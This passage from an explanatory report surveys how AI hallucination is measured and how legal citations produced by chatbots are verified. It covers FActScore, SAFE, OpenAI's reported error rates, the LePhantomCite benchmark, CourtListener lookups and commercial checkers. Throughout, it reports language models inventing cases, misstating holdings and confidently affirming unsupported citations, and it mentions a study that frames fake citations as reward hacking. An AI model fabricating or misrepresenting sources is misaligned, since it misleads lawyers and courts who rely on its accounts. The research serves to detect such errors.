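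In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the biographies with LongFact, a set of model-written questions about concepts and objects on 38 topics. They also replaced Wikipedia with Google as the source of evidence. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), is a model that splits an answer into claims, writes search queries for each one and judges the claim from the results. SAFE can check answers on almost any subject, but its evidence depends on what the search engine returns that day.

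They changed the score too. FActScore rewards brevity, since a model can score 100% by stating one safe fact. SAFE's score, F1@K, also takes account of how many supported claims an answer contains. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

where *K* is the number of facts a reader would ideally want. F1@K combines the two in the same way as an ordinary F1. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 70 supported and 7 unsupported. Their precision is 100% and 91%, but with *K* = 64 their F1@K scores are 27% and 95%. The choice of *K* has a large effect. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at *K* = 64 because its answers contained fewer facts.

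Later versions mostly fix one step each, and *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises several of them. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be verified, which suits answers that mix facts with advice. DnDScore adds the necessary context to each claim, to prevent the kind of loss that turned 50% into 25% in the lease example. FaStFact skips the search when its model's confidence about a claim is already high, and otherwise reads longer stretches of a web page instead of search snippets. Labels have also become more detailed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and gives credit only for supported claims.

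### What OpenAI reports for its models

Developers now use the method in system cards, the documents on safety testing that they publish with new models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The test used LongFact's questions and FActScore's requests for biographies. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, taken from two charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

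| | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3, browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Models have little room to improve on these tests, but the tests are easier than ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. That is more than four times its error rate on any of the three public sets.

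OpenAI also reported that 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error, down from 22.0% for o3. A typical response had between seven and eight claims. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain an error. So either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses. The two response-level figures are therefore a poor guide to how often users encounter any error, major or minor.

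OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the lowest error rate for law. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including "legal and regulatory" and "financial and tax". This is good evidence that a current chatbot with search gets most individual statements right when people ask it about the law. It is much weaker evidence about briefs, because the prompts resembled ChatGPT conversations and the grader looked for factual errors, so a true statement that cites an irrelevant case would presumably pass.

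OpenAI has since moved to harder prompts, and its response-level measure now counts responses with any error, not just a major one. Both changes make its newer results difficult to compare with these. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the rates don't reflect normal use.

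OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again used conversations that users had flagged. It measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the error the user had complained about. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a different figure for the model: a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably not a rate of factual errors about the world, because the benchmark appears under alignment and the accompanying text describes a test of misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card had "barely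 any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

### When the document comes with the question

Some tests supply the evidence and check only whether the model sticks to it. In FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or well over 20,000 words, and must summarise it, answer a question about it or carry out a similar request using only that document. Models from three companies act as judges. They first reject answers that don't fulfil the request, because a vague sentence is easy to support, and then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite, from December 2025, includes an updated version of this test alongside separate tests of memory, search and images.

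Summarisation leaderboards are narrower. The best known, run by the company Vectara, has models summarise articles and uses a small specialised model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, to find summaries that the article does not support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it together with AA-Omniscience under "factuality and truthfulness", but Vectara's leaderboard measures groundedness, while AA-Omniscience measures what a model knows.

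On Vectara's original collection of short articles, the best models had error rates of around 1%, far below the rates on open questions, mainly because the model can read the answer instead of remembering it. Evidence helps even when the model has to find it. In the OpenAI results above, browsing cut o3's error rate on biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%. A summary also rarely calls for added information, and copying sentences from the article is unlikely to introduce errors. Errors already in the source don't count against the model.

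A hallucination rate of 1% on short articles is weak evidence of the rate on a 300-page contract. When Vectara switched to longer and more technical documents in late 2025, several leading models had hallucination rates above 10%. Scoring whole answers also produces higher rates than scoring individual claims, because one bad claim fails the whole answer.

### Checks that need no source

Finding evidence is the slow part of the procedure, so some methods skip it. They assume that a model will give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, and different answers if it has not. A researcher can ask the same question ten times and measure how much the answers disagree.

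Wording gets in the way, since "two years" and "24 months" look different but mean the same. Semantic entropy, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. A model decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go into one group. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

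*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the question is how long a passenger has to sue an airline under the Montreal Convention, and the ten answers are "two years" five times, "three years" three times and "one year" twice. Then *H* = 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.5 bits, which is a warning sign. *H* is 0 if all ten answers are the same, whether they are all "two years", which is correct, or all "three years", which is wrong.

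Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal that it is guessing, but not that it has learned something false, such as a common misconception or a rule that a court has since overruled. The model will repeat that kind of error every time, which is why the consistency method in *Large Legal Fictions* passed so many false answers about case law.

Simply asking a model whether a claim is true has the same weakness. Min and colleagues compared several automatic judges with their freelancers. The table shows the FActScore that each judge gave the three systems.

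| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with Wikipedia | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with no source | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with Wikipedia passages and a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without a source, ChatGPT rated 90% of the claims in its own biographies as correct, while the freelancers had found 58% correct. It was probably relying on much of the same false information that had led to the errors. Giving it Wikipedia passages removed most of the gap.

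Repeated sampling also needs access to the model that wrote the answer, so a law firm cannot apply it to a document of unknown origin. For long answers, some methods turn each claim into a question and ask the model that question several times, which works only if the claim makes sense on its own. High disagreement among the answers is a useful reason to look a claim up, but the claim still needs checking when they agree.

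### How far to trust a model judge

People don't always agree on how to label a claim. When two freelancers labelled the claims in the same biographies for Min and colleagues, they gave the same label 96% of the time for biographies written by InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI. A model judge can hardly agree with a human labeller more often than that.

The automatic version of FActScore has a reported error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between two overall scores, not the share of wrong verdicts. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a judge accepts 15 unsupported claims and rejects 15 supported ones. Its score of 60% is exactly right, although it got 30 claims wrong. In the table, ChatGPT as a judge was better than LLaMA on individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. These mistakes didn't cancel out, so its overall scores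 for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further off than LLaMA's. The 2% figure also depends on choosing the best judge for each system, which requires human labels. The LLaMA combination was within 0.4 points for ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI.

OpenAI compared a grader model's judgments with people's on claims the grader had extracted from typical ChatGPT responses, and they agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements, the grader had tended to find real errors that the people had missed. This is plausible, because checking thirty claims on the web is tedious for a person. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the published error rates, which are 5% or less. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same grader assessed every model.

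False alarms distort the measured error rate especially when the true rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and a judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the true ones, about 20 claims. The measured error rate will be 2.9% instead of 1%. A judge that too readily marks claims as supported would make the measured rate too low.

The choice of evidence affects rough totals less than one might expect. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that uses Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two versions agreed less about errors, which professional users most need to find.

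Model judges also tend to favour text from their own model family, which is why FACTS Grounding uses judges from three companies. In the GPT-5 tests, o3 graded both its own answers and those of its successors. It did much worse than GPT-5 Thinking, so favouritism can't explain the results, but it could have made the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Longer answers can score higher when a judge looks for good points instead of errors. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses a list of criteria for each question, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. On the version for clinicians, the deduction lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

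None of these agreement figures comes from lawyers or doctors checking professional documents. A firm that wants to use a model judge should have its own experts label a sample of claims, then report how many errors the judge missed and how many correct claims it wrongly flagged, as well as the overall agreement rate.

### What the answer leaves out

An answer can mislead without containing a false claim. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but recounts only how she lost her place in the line of succession, not how she regained it and became queen. The chatbot's answer about the lease also misleads by leaving out the landlord's right to deduct repair costs, and no version of the score penalises that omission. F1@K does penalise short answers, but it counts all facts equally, so a model can make up for a missing exception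 by adding trivia.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that legal professionals typically break an answer into separate assertions, verify each one, and then look for critical points in the source document that the answer omits. Its automatic judge follows the same order.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the answer should have contained. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, build this list from the source document. A deposition is sworn testimony taken before trial, and the transcript often exceeds several hundred pages. In their prototype, a model extracts every self-contained fact from the transcript, with its page and line numbers. A second model grades each fact 2 if the summary fully includes it, 1 if it includes part of it and 0 if it is missing. The lawyer sees the missing facts and decides which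 to add. To compare two summaries, the program highlights the facts they share and those that appear in only one.

The prototype also checks citations to the transcript. In one example, a summary put the value of a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but did not specify life insurance, so the program marked the citation as accurate but insufficient. A checker that only matched numbers would have passed it, even though the type of insurance could be the central issue in an insurance dispute.

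Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, but they report no test of how often its verdicts are right. The list of facts is a likely weak spot, because if the first model overlooks an important admission, the program can't report it as missing from the summary. All facts also count equally for now, so a witness's admission of fault counts as much as the name of their street. The researchers plan to let lawyers add facts to the list and mark some as vital.

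## Looking up legal citations in case-law databases

A program can check whether a cited American case exists without understanding any law, because the volume, reporter and page number identify where the case was published. Several checkers look up these citations in CourtListener, a free database that the nonprofit Free Law Project runs. In April 2024 the organisation added a lookup service to help catch citations that AI had invented. Its *Citation Lookup API* (2024) reported nearly ten million citations in the database. The current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, reports 18.1 million.

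### The steps of a lookup

Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", a citation whose volume and page number belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A full check of this citation would take seven steps.

1. Extract the citation. Free Law Project's program Eyecite picks out the volume, reporter and page, here 995 F.2d 348. The lookup service ignores statutes, journal articles and back-references such as "id.", which means the source just cited. It doesn't extract pinpoints either, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own code to capture page numbers like "352–53".
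2. Normalise it. "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous: "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports.
3. Query the database. The service may return one case, several cases (two for "1 H. 150"), no case, or a warning that it doesn't recognise the reporter, as with the made-up "33 Umbrella 422".
4. Compare the name, court and year with those of the case found. The service returns the case's details but leaves the comparison to the user's own program. In this example the names are completely different, so the citation fails. A program that only checked whether 995 F.2d 348 led to a case would have passed it.
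5. Search the opinion for any quotation. The program has to tolerate differences of style but notice a changed word. Liu and colleagues treated "factchecking" for "fact checking" as a matter of style, and "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority" as an error.
6. Go to the cited page. This is possible only if the database's copy of the opinion marks where each printed page begins.
7. Consult a citator to find out whether the decision is still good law. CourtListener doesn't have one yet, although Gao, in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener*, reports that the data for building one is nearly ready.

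Case names are hard to compare because the same name can be written in different ways. CiteCheck AI, a checker from LawDroid, requires the name in a brief to be at least 80% similar to the name in the database. When the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tried it for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), it rejected a real case because his brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. A lower threshold would fix this but accept more wrong names. Checking the court and year helps with near matches. For example, there is a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, as UNC Law Library points out, but it is a 2008 decision from a New York trial court and is unrelated to the fake appeals court decision in *Mata*.

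Searching the web for a case's name alone is a poor substitute for looking up its citation in a database, since many real cases share a name such as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model judge with web search, but without CourtListener, to decide whether 31,980 citations were real. The judge settled 48.5% of the legal citations after a single lookup, compared with 31.8% of the academic ones and 23.1% of the medical ones, and it accepted 90% of those legal citations as real. According to the paper, one search probably confirms that a case of that name exists without confirming its volume and page number. If so, the study undercounts fake legal citations.

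### LePhantomCite, a test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems carry out the whole procedure apart from the citator. It has 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The other 300 are the model-written summaries of holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*. Half of the brief excerpts contain planted errors, of five types:

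| Error type | Number in the dataset | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | Invent a reporter and pick random numbers | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Mismatched name | 189 | Swap in the name or the number of another real case | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong pinpoint | 177 | Choose an earlier page of the same opinion | 830 F.3d at 514 becomes 830 F.3d at 511 |
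| Misquotation | 167 | Have a model replace one or two words with synonyms | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | Have a model change the legal point, or use a wrong holding from *Large Legal Fictions* | A rule about D.C. parole commissioners acting under one statute becomes a rule about the Eighth Amendment |

Each invented case or changed name appears consistently throughout the brief. Otherwise a model could have spotted the error by comparing two mentions of the same case, without looking anything up.

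Liu and colleagues then tested models as agents, which repeatedly choose an action and read the result before choosing the next. The agent could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Its actions included looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching CourtListener or the web by keyword, opening an opinion, searching within it and reading selected lines. To track its progress, the agent kept a written list of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, each marked correct, hallucinated or pending, and updated the list after every action. An earlier design without this list lost track of its verdicts over long sequences of actions.

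One excerpt cited *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* as "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". GPT-5 looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing, because the case starts on page 599. It then tried page 599 and found the case. A program that stopped after the first lookup would have wrongly reported the case as fake. GPT-5 confirmed both quotations in the text, but CourtListener's copy had no page markers, so it marked the pinpoint citation to pages 608-09 as pending and didn't flag it.

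The researchers ran five models in this framework. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which organises its work in its own way, and gave it access to CourtListener and the web. The results cover 390 of the texts.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% |
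| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 35.1% |

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 finds about 84 and raises roughly 122 false alarms. Claude Code finds about 63 and raises roughly 20. A lawyer checking a brief before filing it should probably prefer GPT-5's results, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed fake citation may lead to a sanction. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might not have time to check that many false alarms.

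GPT-5's precision may be slightly inflated relative to the other systems'. Liu and colleagues reviewed many of its false alarms and found that some were real mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. They corrected the answer key accordingly, but they describe no similar review of the other systems' false alarms. Still, GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had left in briefs to federal appeals courts, which suggests it could be useful in practice.

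### Which errors the agents miss

The overall scores hide large differences between the types of error. The table gives recall for four of the systems.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
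| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Recall was lowest on pinpoint errors for five of the six systems, including GPT-5 (all except Qwen3.6-27B), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error to detect across all systems. Misrepresented content may still matter more, because a wrong holding can mislead a court, while a wrong page usually only wastes a reader's time.

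The perfect scores on non-existent cases came from an easy test, because the planted fakes cited reporters that don't exist, which the lookup service can recognise without searching for the case. Fakes in court filings are usually more plausible. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives an example from a real filing, *Renschler v. Yosh*, 909 F. Supp. 2d 1197. That citation uses a genuine reporter, so a program has to determine whether the case is fake or merely missing from the database.

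Missing page numbers can explain only part of the poor results on pinpoints. Liu and colleagues blame them, rather than the models' ability, in a blog post on the benchmark, but only 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, while GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pinpoints. Claude Code used the same database and missed almost all of them. Verma's experiment also suggests that models have trouble with this task even when they have the text, because GPT-5 accepted wrong pages whose text it had been given. Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because a court's discussion often runs over several pages and Liu and colleagues describe no check that the new page fails to support the claim.

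Other failures had more to do with persistence than with law. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the median excerpt has only two citations. Running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. It repeated the same citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts, usually after a dead end. Another 30.6% of the missed errors came from lapses such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. Newer models probably waste fewer steps, but real briefs are much longer than the excerpts. The longest one the researchers collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

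### When a real case is missing from the database

CourtListener could not find about 10% (2,854) of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of the missing citations were to Westlaw or Lexis. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a publisher's document number, such as Westlaw's "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may have the decision but not its Westlaw or Lexis number.

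A program that treated every failed lookup as a fake would therefore flag about four real cases in an honest brief with 40 citations. The test set had 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, and the systems differed greatly in how they handled them:

| | Share of the missing but correct citations flagged as false |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
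| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

This may explain why search raised Gemini's recall but lowered its precision from 25.3% to 16.9%. With search, Gemini could look for a case and fail to find it. GPT-5 more often kept looking. It confirmed 40 of the missing citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. For instance, when CourtListener had nothing for 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 found a federal court document online that cited the same case with the same number.

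Claude Code instead tended to look for the opinion and ignore the number. This avoids false alarms but misses real cases cited with another case's number. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision as 2019 WL 1396975, which is the number of an unrelated New York case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. LePhantomCite gives little idea of how often a checker would miss this error, because Liu and colleagues never altered a citation that CourtListener couldn't find. A system that approved Westlaw numbers without checking them would therefore have scored only slightly lower.

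The gap can also be much larger than 10%. For *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tried to retrieve 329 opinions that cite other cases. In August 2025 they found the full text of only 239 in CourtListener, so 27% were missing.

### Paid databases and CanLII

Westlaw and Lexis fill most of these gaps, and they have the page numbers, which come from commercial publishers' editions. But Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page. People who represent themselves are the most likely to draft with a chatbot and the least likely to have a subscription, so verifying every case, as they are warned to do, is harder for them than for a law firm.

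Looking up cases is simpler in Canada, where CanLII gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. The country's law societies fund it through their federation. An Ontario human rights tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The citation for that tribunal's decision, *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association*, 2025 HRTO 2715, at para. 37, refers to a numbered paragraph, so readers can check it without a publisher's page numbers.

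As of May 2026, CanLII did not allow AI agents to use its database, so an open-source program could not check citations there, although a person could do so for free. CourtListener is open to programs but has more gaps. Liu and colleagues want American courts to publish all opinions for free in an official format, which would help more with pinpoint citations and unreported decisions than a better model would.

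### How reliable citators are

Even a lawyer who subscribes to every database can't be sure that a citator correctly shows how later cases have treated a decision. The main citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 comparison by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had marked the later case as treating the earlier one negatively. All three had done so for only 53 pairs. Hellyer judged that Shepard's had missed or mislabelled 33%, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. These rates are eight years old and come from a sample of difficult cases, so they don't measure how often citators are wrong today, but they show that two paid services can give different answers about the same case.

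Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do the same work, using Hellyer's corrected labels as the answer key. Each model read the paragraphs in which a later case discussed an earlier one and chose a label. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad labels, with 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the finer labels, with 67.7%. But 156 of the 239 pairs had "limited or distinguished" as an acceptable broad label, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 pairs in which the earlier decision had been invalidated, which are the ones lawyers most need to know about. The test was also easier than a working citator's task, because the models were given the relevant paragraphs and didn't have to find them.

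Citators have more trouble flagging an overruled rule when it is cited through another case, as in the Lexis+ AI answer that relied on *Casey* by way of *Reynolds*. Lexis now has an orange "At Risk" signal for this. According to LexisNexis (2025), it marks a case that cited another decision, approvingly or neutrally, on a point of law that a third case later overruled.

The legal software company Filevine has a program that lets a lawyer highlight a passage in an opinion and search for later cases with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the opinion. It can find two decisions that contradict each other even if neither mentions the other. Filevine reports that the program caught all 14 such conflicts in a test set, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. That is unsurprising, since those services work from citations and the conflicting decisions did not cite each other. However, a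 lawyer who highlights one holding might not learn that a court reversed the decision on another holding. Filevine told Legal Tech Monitor that it had not tested whether highlighting the full opinion would solve this.

### Checkers on sale and in the courts

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists seven automated citation checkers for lawyers, some of which work in Microsoft Word and others on websites. CaseRead and GroundTruth are free, while CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document. Some checkers only confirm that a case exists. Others, including BriefCatch RealityCheck, also use AI to look for misquotations and inaccurate holdings. Black advises buyers to ask which case-law database a tool relies on, which is sensible because many false alarms come from gaps in the database.

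The large publishers have checkers too. Westlaw's Quick Check verifies citations and quotations, and Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Core Monthly Release Notes June 2025* (2025) describes an update that also looks for mischaracterised cases. Clearbrief produces a report for the lawyer who signs a filing. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) reports that it matches Westlaw numbers to cases in the LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex databases. Independent developers have built other checkers. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, offers PelAIkan, which is based on his database of court decisions, and Kirin Chang, a legal scholar, runs cite.review, which is free and open-source.

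Independent tests are scarce. Ambrogi gave CiteCheck AI the filing from *Mata*, and it flagged every invented case within about 50 seconds. He then gave it one of his own appellate briefs with a couple of fake citations added, and it caught those too. But it also flagged his real Westlaw-only citations, with the same message it gave for the fakes. Two documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results agree with LePhantomCite's finding that outright inventions are easy to catch and that gaps in the database cause false alarms.

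Filevine's test of its own checker is larger. Its staff ran the program on all 2,073 citations in 68 filings by lawyers in federal cases where a judge had identified suspected AI errors. It flagged 38.2% of the citations, or about 792, and verified the rest. Of the flagged citations, 174 had severe errors, meaning that the brief misdescribed the holding or that the citation led to the wrong case or to none. Legal Tech Monitor reports that the checker caught the defects that the courts had already identified. This is encouraging for recall, but we can learn little about precision without a count of the false alarms among the other 618 or so flags. The test also included no filings known to be clean. Among the citation-heavy filings, the lowest share of citations flagged was about 9%. Filevine's case law comes mainly from CourtListener, so some of those flags may be due to cases missing from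 its database.

Vendors also sell tools to courts. Thomson Reuters (2026) has introduced a version of its assistant CoCounsel for judges and their clerks, with KeyCite checks on the citations in its answers, and eCourtDate markets *AI Detection* as a way to screen incoming filings for cases that don't exist. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, Walter (2026) proposes requiring lawyers to submit the cited cases with each filing, so that a program could check them before the filing entered the record. This would avoid the coverage problem, because the program would not depend on a free database for the text. But lawyers could still submit invented opinions, as Mata's did, so the court would still have to compare the copies with an official source.

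Some courts currently require a person to check citations. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver posted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, the court can punish violations by striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a financial penalty.

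### What a successful lookup does not prove

A successful lookup shows that a case exists, but a lawyer also needs to know whether the model described its holding correctly. LePhantomCite took 300 summaries from *Large Legal Fictions* that all cite a real case by its correct name and number. All of them would pass a lookup, even though the model got the holding wrong in 258.

In Filevine's sample of filings, one brief cited *Watson v. State of California* for the proposition that a state law imposes a duty to summon medical care for prisoners. The case exists, but according to the opinion, the law gives broad immunity, and Watson lost. Another brief added the word "first" to a federal statute on mortgage lending, which changed when the time limit for suing began. A case-law lookup would not have checked that citation, because it covers only cases.

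A genuine court document can cite a case that doesn't exist. GPT-5 accepted 2006 WL 644442 partly because another court document cited it, and it happened to be right. But judges who sanction lawyers often quote the fake citations. According to UNC Law Library, by 5 June 2026 Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw on 797. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case name in such a decision to the real case with the same number. A program that counts mentions or follows links could therefore accept a fake case, so it should open the cited opinion and check that the name at the top matches the one in the citation.

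## Testing whether a cited source supports the claim

Citations that pass a lookup but don't support the claim are common in court. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database on 19 October 2026, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Verma measured how well language models detect such errors, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and about 750 from briefs. The model receives a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gives no page. It answers yes or no and explains why. The test covers only citations that directly support a legal point with a case, which are about 70% of the case citations in both collections.

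Verma planted errors by changing the citation but not the surrounding text. The easiest errors replace the cited case with one from an unrelated document. Harder ones substitute another case that the same opinion cited a little earlier, so the topic is often similar. The hardest keep the case and change only the pinpoint, for example from page 105 to page 112. The collection of briefs lacks the preceding paragraphs, so it has no errors of the second kind.

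Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The table shows five of the configurations.

| | Opinions: unrelated case caught | Opinions: related case caught | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: false positive rate | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: false positive rate |
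|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o catches the largest share of wrong pages in opinions, but it also flags 35% of the correct citations. A checker that flagged 35% of citations at random would catch 35% of the wrong pages, so GPT-4o beats chance by only 26 points, compared with 44 for GPT-5.

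At most 145 case citations in the collection of briefs give a page number, so GPT-5's 77% on briefs has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. Verma suggests that models do better on briefs because briefs make narrower claims, so a mismatch with a wrong page is more obvious, but did not test this explanation. All the models in the study now have successors, but Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the checking agents they tested on LePhantomCite.

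### Why models accept the wrong page

Two pages of one opinion usually concern the same dispute and area of law, and models tend to accept a page on the same topic even when it doesn't support the claim. One of Verma's paragraphs quotes *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier* on courts' duty to harmonise a jury's answers. Verma changed the page number from the correct 1464 to 1467, where the court discusses a company's business justifications in an antitrust claim and mentions the jury only in passing. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "expressly holds" that courts must adopt a consistent view.

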